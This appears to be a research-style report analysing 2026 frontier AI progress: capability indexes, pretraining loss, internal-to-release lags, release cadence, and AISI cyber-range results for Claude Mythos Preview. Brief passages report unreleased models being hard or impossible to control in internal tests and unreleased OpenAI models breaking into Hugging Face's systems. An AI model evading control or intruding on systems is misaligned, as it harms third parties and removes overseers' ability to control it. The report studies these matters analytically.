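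Anthropic's acceleration could also be the same one OpenAI had gone through earlier, if large-scale reinforcement learning caused both. Writing after METR's assessment in a thread that began in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores on the ordinary ECI show no similar change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled.

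### Tests from outside Anthropic

In June 2026, Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview is well ahead of the trend even at the low end of its interval. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some commentators saw little difference between the two.

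The gap was also hard to see at first because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on several of the first benchmarks used to compare them. It became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks. When existing tests are too easy, a jump in capability can go unnoticed until someone writes better ones.

The index isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI took many scores from the developers' own reports, including a perfect score on a benchmark that Anthropic designed. Most of the tests also measure how well a model exploits known software flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws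 with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code library.

Outside researchers also saw a large gain on an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those insights. But the test covered only one problem, which was unusually easy to check.

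METR could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every 89 days, that interval spans about eight months of progress. The estimate shows that the model is very capable, but it is too imprecise to show a step equal to five months of progress. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

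### Gemini 4 and Google's internal index

Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an internal index. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes steady growth on that index and concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

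That explanation suggests a temporary lead like GPT-4's, but Argon alone can't confirm it.

The launch looked larger from outside. Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model scored 53 on its index, 23 points above Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Google hadn't released a model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, and during that time Gemini 3.8 Flash had reached 41. Almost half of the apparent jump was therefore public before Argon was released.

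Argon also only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was close to the industry trend on Epoch AI's index. As with Fable 5 at Anthropic, a large gain brought one company level with its rivals without moving the industry far from its trend.

Neither company attributes its step change to the way it was measured, and both explanations allow for another step. Anthropic could make another research advance, and Google could put another unusually large amount of computing power into a single model. Anthropic has since published several scores, which suggest that its rate of progress also changed, whereas DeepMind's report describes a trend that had not changed by October.

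### What pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss can still measure progress when hard benchmarks are scarce, because no model comes close to predicting text perfectly. Developers often express it as perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using them to help set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan's post was a reply.

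The loss of Anthropic's models shows no obvious sudden drop at Mythos Preview. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 0.027 a year. Over the next 22 months, it fell to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, or 0.016 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or 0.022 a year. But 机器之心 gives no loss for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the 22-month average could hide a sudden drop just before Mythos Preview.

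The unreleased models show a larger change. By November, the best internal model's loss was 0.025 below Mythos Preview's, a fall of about 0.04 a year. That is twice the average rate between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, although mixing release dates with internal dates probably exaggerates the difference here too.

OpenAI's loss trend bends much more sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on its own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A later internal model, which they left out of the fit, had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. A drop of that size would take sixteen months at the old rate and ten weeks at the new one.

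gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Larger training runs followed within months. That would be a large catch-up, and it could explain the gains without AI having accelerated the research.

机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in capability, as measured by the ECI. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect gains from post-training and can change without a similar change in the finished model. The values below show loss and the ECI diverging for four OpenAI models.

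| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 was one of the largest in OpenAI's history, but it does not show up in the loss figures. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Loss and AECI scores also diverge for Claude models. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 each gained almost 5 AECI points over the previous model, but loss fell by 0.002 for Fable 5.1 and 0.011 for Fable 5.2.

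Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, ECI scores still rise about half as fast as the open-weight record. If closed models behave similarly, roughly half of their progress comes from something other than better base models, so capability could jump while loss falls smoothly. The lack of a visible jump in Anthropic's loss therefore doesn't contradict the five-month lead on the AECI.

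### How far to trust the developers' figures

Anthropic had reasons to present Mythos Preview as a leap. A leap attracts customers and investors, and it supported the company's decision to restrict the release. Anthropic also had a reason to attribute the gain to people rather than AI, because the model would have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if AI had doubled the pace of research. Most of the company's range of ratios, from 1.86 to 4.3, is above 2, so its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold depended on crediting people for the gain, and it kept the details behind that attribution secret.

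METR's work only partly supports this account. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, which fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. But it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

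Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help rival developers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the main cause of the acceleration.

The AECI may also favour Anthropic's models. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but used the public settings for OpenAI's models, so Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the test conditions. The gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was 4.7 points on the AECI but at most about 1.5 on Epoch AI's index. Some of this difference arises because the two indexes use different scales, as o1 and o3 are about one and a half times as far apart on the AECI as on Epoch AI's index.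 The rest could mean that Anthropic's private tests measure progress that public tests don't, or that the company improves fastest on the tests it watches most closely.

Kaplan also uses the loss figures to argue against using loss alone as a limit. His best examples are models whose capability rose while their loss stayed flat. He also warns that a developer facing such a limit could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. For now, no limit exists and a low loss is something to be proud of. If developers adopt one, they will have a reason to report higher losses, and outsiders will find it harder to tell a real slowdown from a change in how a developer trains or tests its base models.

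## The documented lag between finishing a model and releasing it

Both o3 and Claude Mythos Preview existed inside their companies well before outsiders could use them. It's hard to say how typical that is, because developers rarely publish the dates. The documented lags range from six weeks to ten months, but they start from different events, so comparing them directly is misleading. For models that reach the general public, competition has probably shortened the wait since GPT-4. But by the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both using unreleased models, and Anthropic had no plans to release one of them.

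### The dated cases

The table gives the known dates. "By" means the model existed on that date and may have existed earlier. A blank cell means the date is unknown or the event hasn't happened.

| Model | End of pretraining | First internal use | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 | | | 14 Mar 2023 |
| o1 | | | | 12 Sep 2024 (preview), 5 Dec 2024 (full, in ChatGPT), 17 Dec 2024 (full, for software developers) |
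| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2024? | | | Jun 2024, new version Oct 2024 |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | | By Jul 2025 | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 Feb 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | | | 9 Jun 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 Jun 2026 (Fable 5) |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | | By 15 Jul 2026 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | Before 3 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | Sep 2026, days later |
| OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | | By 8 Sep 2026 | | |
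| OpenAI model behind the October manuscripts | | By 6 Oct 2026 | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | | By 28 Oct 2026 | |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders of the safety organisation Redwood Research, treats August as the end of pretraining, which leaves time for the six months of post-training that Ryan Lowe described.

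Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when an internal project called Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. But the existence of Q* doesn't show that OpenAI had a finished model in 2023. The ten months run from an early research result to a product, and OpenAI must have spent some of that time building the model. The full version of o1 reached ChatGPT users almost three months after the preview, so counting from November 2023 to that release gives a lag of thirteen months.

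The training date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The lag was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine months if he meant the October one. Both ranges could be right if Anthropic made the October version by giving the same base model more post-training. Amodei also didn't specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone.

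In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its researchers didn't expect to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, released in August, was a different model. The olympiad model therefore existed by July, but the announcement gave no release date from which to calculate a lag.

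### Is Fable 5 the public version of Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company released it only to partners, on 7 April. Its documented lag from first internal use to restricted release is therefore 42 days. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, but that period covers two models. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "a new large language model" and, in its launch announcement, offered to partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

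The 105 days are still a useful measure of how long the public waited for a model about as capable as one that Anthropic's staff already had, except in the subjects that Fable 5's safeguards block. Anthropic expected partners to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. It had restricted Mythos Preview largely because that model could find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards block that subject, so the general public was still waiting for comparable cybersecurity capability after 9 June.

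The public also lost access almost immediately. According to Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export-control order and restored it on 1 July. The wait was 127 days if counted to 1 July.

Fable 5's own lag is unknown. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release but doesn't say when it began.

### How the starting date changes the answer

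The next table calculates lags from the dates above and from the dates of o3's preview and release.

| Case | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | General release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Q* known to exist | Preview release | 10 months |
| o1 | Q* known to exist | Full release | 13 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | "Training" | General release | 2–5 months |
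| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | "Training" | General release | 6–9 months |
| o3 | Public preview | General release | 117 days |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Restricted release | 42 days |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | First internal use | General release of a similar model | 105 days |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Restricted release | General release of a similar model | 63 days |
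| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted release | General release | A few days |

Mythos Preview's 42-day lag is about a fifth of GPT-4's seven months, but the two figures measure different periods. GPT-4's runs from the end of pretraining to public release, while Mythos Preview's runs from when staff began using the model to its release to partners. If Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos Preview two months before staff began using it, to take an invented figure, the lag would be nearly three and a half months to the partner release and five and a half months to Fable 5, which is not much shorter than GPT-4's.

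Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, published in August 2026, provides one weak clue about the real date. It summarises comments by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said that Anthropic had finished training a model called "Metis" in February and still hadn't formally released it. "Metis" may be a mishearing of "Mythos". If so, Patel probably meant a version that had already been through some post-training, because staff were using the model by 24 February.

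### Why a trained model isn't ready for release

A developer still has months of work to do on a model after pretraining. Anthropic called the version of Mythos Preview that staff received on 24 February the "first early version", and ran most of its published tests on a later, final version. So the 42 days include further training as well as testing, and weights copied on the first day of internal use would have differed from those of the model that partners received in April.

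A developer also has to build safeguards, some of which are separate from the model. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are AI systems that look for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic spent several months improving them before it considered a general release safe. The model's weights could already have been finished during that time.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists further tasks, including designing interfaces, arranging secure access through cloud companies, and dealing with lawyers and the press. Developers also train a public model for jobs such as making slides and animations, which don't help a company's own AI researchers. Staff can therefore use a model for research long before it is good enough to sell.

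Companies have also begun to add checks before internal use. Early signs of Mythos Preview's ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours testing the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Such checks lengthen the lag if it is measured from the end of training, but not if it is measured from first internal use.

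### Unreleased models in late 2026

The best-documented unreleased model is Anthropic's internal "Model 2", which the company disclosed in a risk report. The report came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

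Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) instead describes Model 2 as the next flagship and says it simply hadn't finished the usual tests. Anthropic's own statement is the better evidence, and the unfinished tests are compatible with it, since a company has little reason to complete release tests on a model it doesn't plan to release.

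*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), suggests other reasons Anthropic might have kept Model 2 internal. The model might be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals. Its scores are consistent with specialisation. Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers.

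Model 2's lead over public models on the general index didn't last long. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 48 days after the end of the period the risk report covers, and its lead over Fable 5 was about three times Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. The public can therefore get an equally capable model within weeks, even if the first one is never released.

OpenAI hasn't published when it first used GPT-6 Astra internally, but staff clearly had the model before customers did. On 14 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations 20 days later, on 3 September, and promised paying users access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) also reports that Astra's hacking ability delayed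 the launch.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding product, as saying that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. He said productivity rose so much that some products planned for the middle of 2027 would be ready six months early. He was promoting a product that runs on Astra, so this isn't a neutral measurement. But a team would need at least several weeks with a model to see a change in productivity and rearrange its plans.

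OpenAI had a more capable model than GPT-6 Astra within five days of Astra's launch, and possibly before it. On 8 September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a group of agents running on a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI didn't name the model, so there is no release date to compare with the announcement.

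In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The model may have been the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof or a later one. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that a staff mathematician at Anthropic produced the company's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude that the public can't use. Such results show that a very capable model existed on a certain date, but not whether it was good at anything besides mathematics or whether anyone could have turned it into a product.

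Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is an intermediate case. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the model first on its index on 28 October, while Google was still limiting access to selected users. Outsiders therefore knew roughly how capable it was, even though the public couldn't use it.

### Staff who doubt that some models can be released

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios on a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to release their strongest models at all. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some people wanted to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

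An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that safety work has to start during training, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a training delay in an essay six days later.

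The report has many sources, but they are anonymous, and it doesn't identify the models or specify how long the companies have had them. It is good evidence that staff disagree about release, but the lag between training and release can't be calculated from it. A delay after training lengthens that lag because a finished model stays inside the company for longer, but a delay before pretraining only postpones when a powerful model exists.

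### Is the lag getting shorter or longer?

Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the lag between finishing a model and releasing it. They believe companies now release most models fairly soon after finishing and testing them, and that OpenAI probably can't risk holding back a leading model for seven months again. Rivals took almost a year to beat GPT-4 but less than four months to beat o1, so a company that waited seven months today might launch a model that was already behind.

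Buck's median guess is that working inside an AI company is as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median estimate. His estimate covers safety methods and research ideas as well as new models, so it doesn't measure release lag. It also assumes the outsider hears a lot of industry gossip.

Dylan Patel took the opposite view in August. According to Wallstreetcn, he thought releases were clearly slowing, companies were adding overcautious classifiers to reassure regulators, and the gap between internal and public models was growing. No public model had raised the record on Epoch AI's index since early June, which was consistent with his account. But Fable 5.1 and Astra came out within about two weeks of his comments, so at least part of the slowdown was temporary.

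Dwarkesh Patel argues more generally that as AI takes over more of the research, preparing a model for customers will slow down the much more valuable work of building its successor. Companies may also fear a public or political backlash if each launch threatens more jobs. The leading company could then decide that ordinary sales aren't worth the trouble. This forecast underrates companies' continuing need for customers' money to pay for computing power, which pushes them to release models. Buck and Anders accept a weaker version of Patel's argument. They expect competition to keep the lag short unless one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its own models are speeding up its research.

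A private lead might also sustain itself. Liberty points out that releasing a model doesn't close the gap if each unreleased model helps build the next before rivals catch up with the last. Whether this happens depends on how much the models speed up research and how quickly the methods spread to other companies.

The dated cases can't settle the dispute, because no two of them record the same two milestones for models released several years apart. GPT-4 and the June version of Sonnet come closest, and they suggest that the lag fell from seven months for GPT-4 to between two and five months for Sonnet. There is no comparable case for 2026.

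Anthropic's index provides another measure of the lag, the time a public Claude model took to match an internal one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the August 2026 internal model in September, after roughly a month. Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model in November, was still 2.4 points below the September internal model, so that lag was more than a month. This suggests that the gap at Anthropic grew during the autumn, although the comparison covers only two models and the 2.4-point difference could partly be measurement error.

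The two readings may also describe different models. Companies may quickly release the models they intend to sell, but keep research versions and models with dangerous abilities internal for longer or never release them. The average lag for released models could then fall even as the best internal model moved further ahead of the best public one.

### Why the same lag now hides more capability

The gain hidden by a release lag is the rate of progress multiplied by the length of the wait, as it is for the gain between two records. The table shows this gain, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for Epoch AI's two trend rates and for a hypothetical rate twice as fast as the current one.

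| Rate of progress | 42-day lag | 3-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 28 points a year (invented) | 3.2 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

At the rate of ordinary progress in GPT-4's time, models gained 3.5 points during a seven-month lag, the same amount they gain in three months at the rate since September 2024. Competition could therefore have cut the lag by more than half without narrowing the capability gap between public models and the frontier. If the rate of progress doubled again, the lag would have to fall to about six weeks to keep that gap the same size.

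If METR's time horizon doubles every 196 days, a company with a four-month lag has an unreleased model that can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best public model can. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the factor is about 2.5.

These figures describe steady progress. When a model is a step change, the extra gain also stays hidden until release. The formula would have underestimated the capabilities Anthropic had in March 2026, because Mythos Preview, then unreleased, was about five months ahead of the company's trend.

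The speed of progress therefore matters to the debate about internal models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. If this is right, a lag that was tolerable in 2025 now conceals considerably more progress, even if companies release models as promptly as before.

Amodei later proposed a legal waiting period, which he discusses in his November essay on pacing AI development. As Dwarkesh Patel describes it, a developer would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. This would slow the research without requiring an earlier release. In principle, customers could use a model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it to build its successor.

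Patel wants to add a condition that a model must be publicly available for at least 90 days before its developer can use it for AI research. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have used its Mythos-class models this way until about 7 September 2026, 90 days after Fable 5's launch, rather than from late February. Companies would have a strong reason to release models quickly, but also a reason to release them before the safeguards were ready, so Patel would still let them take time to build classifiers and monitoring.

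### What disclosure rules reveal

California's SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks from models they use internally. According to Buck and Anders, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They don't give outsiders a public record of when each model came into use. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to its partner release in less than half the three-month reporting interval, so a model like it could start and finish its internal period between two reports.

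Anthropic publishes more than this under its own safety policy. It issues a system card with every major release, as well as risk reports that cover all its models. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must also publish an analysis of the new risks. This requirement takes effect when the model is released, so it doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure of unreleased models.

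The risk reports can reveal such models, as the August report did with Model 2. But that report was a month out of date when it appeared, which thezvi thinks is a long time at the current pace. The previous report came out in February. If the next one also took six months and was a month out of date, the public would first read in February 2027 about a model that entered use on 16 July 2026. That seven-month delay would be as long as the wait for GPT-4.

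A report that mentions a model may still leave out the dates. The August report describes what Anthropic used Model 2 for and roughly how it compared with Mythos 5, but not when training finished. OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI. According to Liberty, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This figure shows how important internal use has become, but not which models did the work or when they first became available.

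Some unreleased models become known because something goes wrong. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills cites the incident as evidence of how powerful unreleased models have become. Such an accident proves that a model exists but gives little indication of how many others a company has.

### How selective the known cases are

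The models with known dates are not a fair sample. Buck and Anders cite GPT-4 and o1 as big examples of capabilities that insiders knew about early, so the lags for those models are likely to be unusually long. Anthropic gave the date of Mythos Preview's first internal use while explaining a safety check it had never done before. Companies have little reason to publish that date for an ordinary upgrade. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out twelve days apart, and it isn't known when staff started using either. If ordinary upgrades reach customers quickly, the documented cases overstate the typical lag.

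Unreleased models cause the opposite error. Their lags haven't ended, so an average of completed lags omits them. Unless Anthropic has since released Model 2 under another name, its lag had passed four and a half months by early December 2026. The average would also omit the olympiad model and whatever OpenAI used for its mathematics.

Including every unreleased model wouldn't produce a good average either, because Anthropic trains many exploratory versions that it never means to release, and most of them may be no better than its public models. The useful date for judging a company's lead over the public is when outsiders first get a model as capable as its best internal one. Anthropic's scores for three internal models in 2026 allow a rough estimate of that date, but only for one company, over a few months, and on an index that the company calculates itself.

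## Release frequency and how gains are spread over checkpoints

When a developer releases models more often, gains have less time to build up between launches, so steady progress should reach the public in smaller steps. But a sudden jump stays the same size however often the developer releases models. Public scores show both effects. Tests of early and late versions of the same model suggest that a large gain is usually spread over several checkpoints.

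### Releases and records by year

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026. The total includes each size and each dated update as a separate model, while the next column groups everything a company released on one day as a single launch. The last column shows how many points, on average, a record-setting model gained over the previous record.

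| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total | Separate launches | Record models | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 18 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 37 | 28 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 2026 to 1 Sep | 11 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 19 | 4 | 1.9 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of models rose by almost half, but records rose only from six to seven. Many of the extra models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 nano, which customers wanted but didn't advance the frontier, so the number of releases is a poor guide to how finely developers divide their gains.

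The average gain per record fell after 2024, but o1-mini and o1 account for 12.7 of the 16.5 points gained in 2024. The other four records that year added about 1 point each, less than the typical record since then.

Releases didn't speed up in the first eight months of 2026 either. The 25 models and 19 launches in that period match the pace of 2025. Anthropic launched more often, with seven launches in eight months compared with six in all of 2025, while Google slowed down.

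Releases became more frequent in the autumn. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. In all, at least 13 of these releases are missing from the September data. Including them brings the 2026 total to at least 38, already more than in 2025.

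Fable 5.1 set a record in Lee's scores, though by very little, and GPT-6 Astra then set another. Fable 5.2 must also have set one, because Hong puts it at the top of the index with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days later. So 2026 has had at least seven records, and 2025 had seven.

Counts for the whole industry make the pace look much faster than it is for a single developer. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in 2026. But in 2026 the average gap between Anthropic's releases was 29 days, and between OpenAI's it was 35. If seven companies each release a model every 56 days, on evenly staggered dates, the industry releases one every 8 days. If an eighth company joins at the same pace, the gap falls to 7 days, even though no company is releasing models more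 often.

Segreto's count is incomplete because it includes no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, while Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026. The distinction still matters for unreleased models. A rival's launch can raise the public record and so reduce the lead of a company's secret model, but it doesn't give anyone else access to that model.

### Splitting a large gain into small launches

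Segreto thinks part of the speed-up came from a one-time change, in which companies stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began to sell the versions in between. Anthropic's Opus models are an example of how this affects the public record.

| Model | Release date | Score | Days since previous | Gain | Expected gain at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | – | – | – |
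| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 70 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 | 57 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Opus 5 scored 11.6 points higher than Opus 4.5, close to the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic released three models in between, so the gain came over four launches instead of one, though Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 accounted for three-quarters of it.

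OpenAI's standard GPT-5 models gained 11.1 points over five releases in eleven months, and those gains were uneven too. GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 0.4 points lower. GPT-5.2 then gained 3.7 points in 28 days. Most of these differences are within the error margin of a few points, so some of the unevenness is probably noise.

Google's smaller Flash models came out even faster. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a run from Gemini 3.5 Flash in May to 3.8 Flash in September. Epoch AI's data cover the first three, which scored 154.4, 154.1 and 157.1. The 3-point gain from the second to the third came in 23 days, when the trend would predict 0.9 points.

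Meanwhile, Google's larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which the company had expected to release in June, still hadn't appeared. Shao cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded internal candidates for Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. A flagship's delay can therefore mean that the unreleased gain is small. The newspaper's sources said that changes to Flash need less computing power, so several teams can try different ideas at once.

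Results from the autumn are also mixed. Gemini 4 Neon scored 1 point above Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, three weeks after Carbon appeared there. Its main advantage was that it cost about 17% less per task, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised it on cost as well as ability. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra in about eleven weeks. Fable 5.1 had gained 4 points over Fable 5 in twelve weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis revised its index during the autumn, so the September and November gains aren't on exactly the same scale.

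### Early and final versions of the same model

Launches show only the checkpoints a developer chooses to release. Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case where we can see what happens between launches, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated two versions of it.

AISI used two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site. Nobody defends either network, so both are easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

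| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for an early version of the model, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the newer results. Half of the gain over Opus 4.6 in completed attacks on "The Last Ones" was already in the early version, and half came later. But completed attacks are an all-or-nothing score, and the early version's advantage looks less sudden when partial progress counts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

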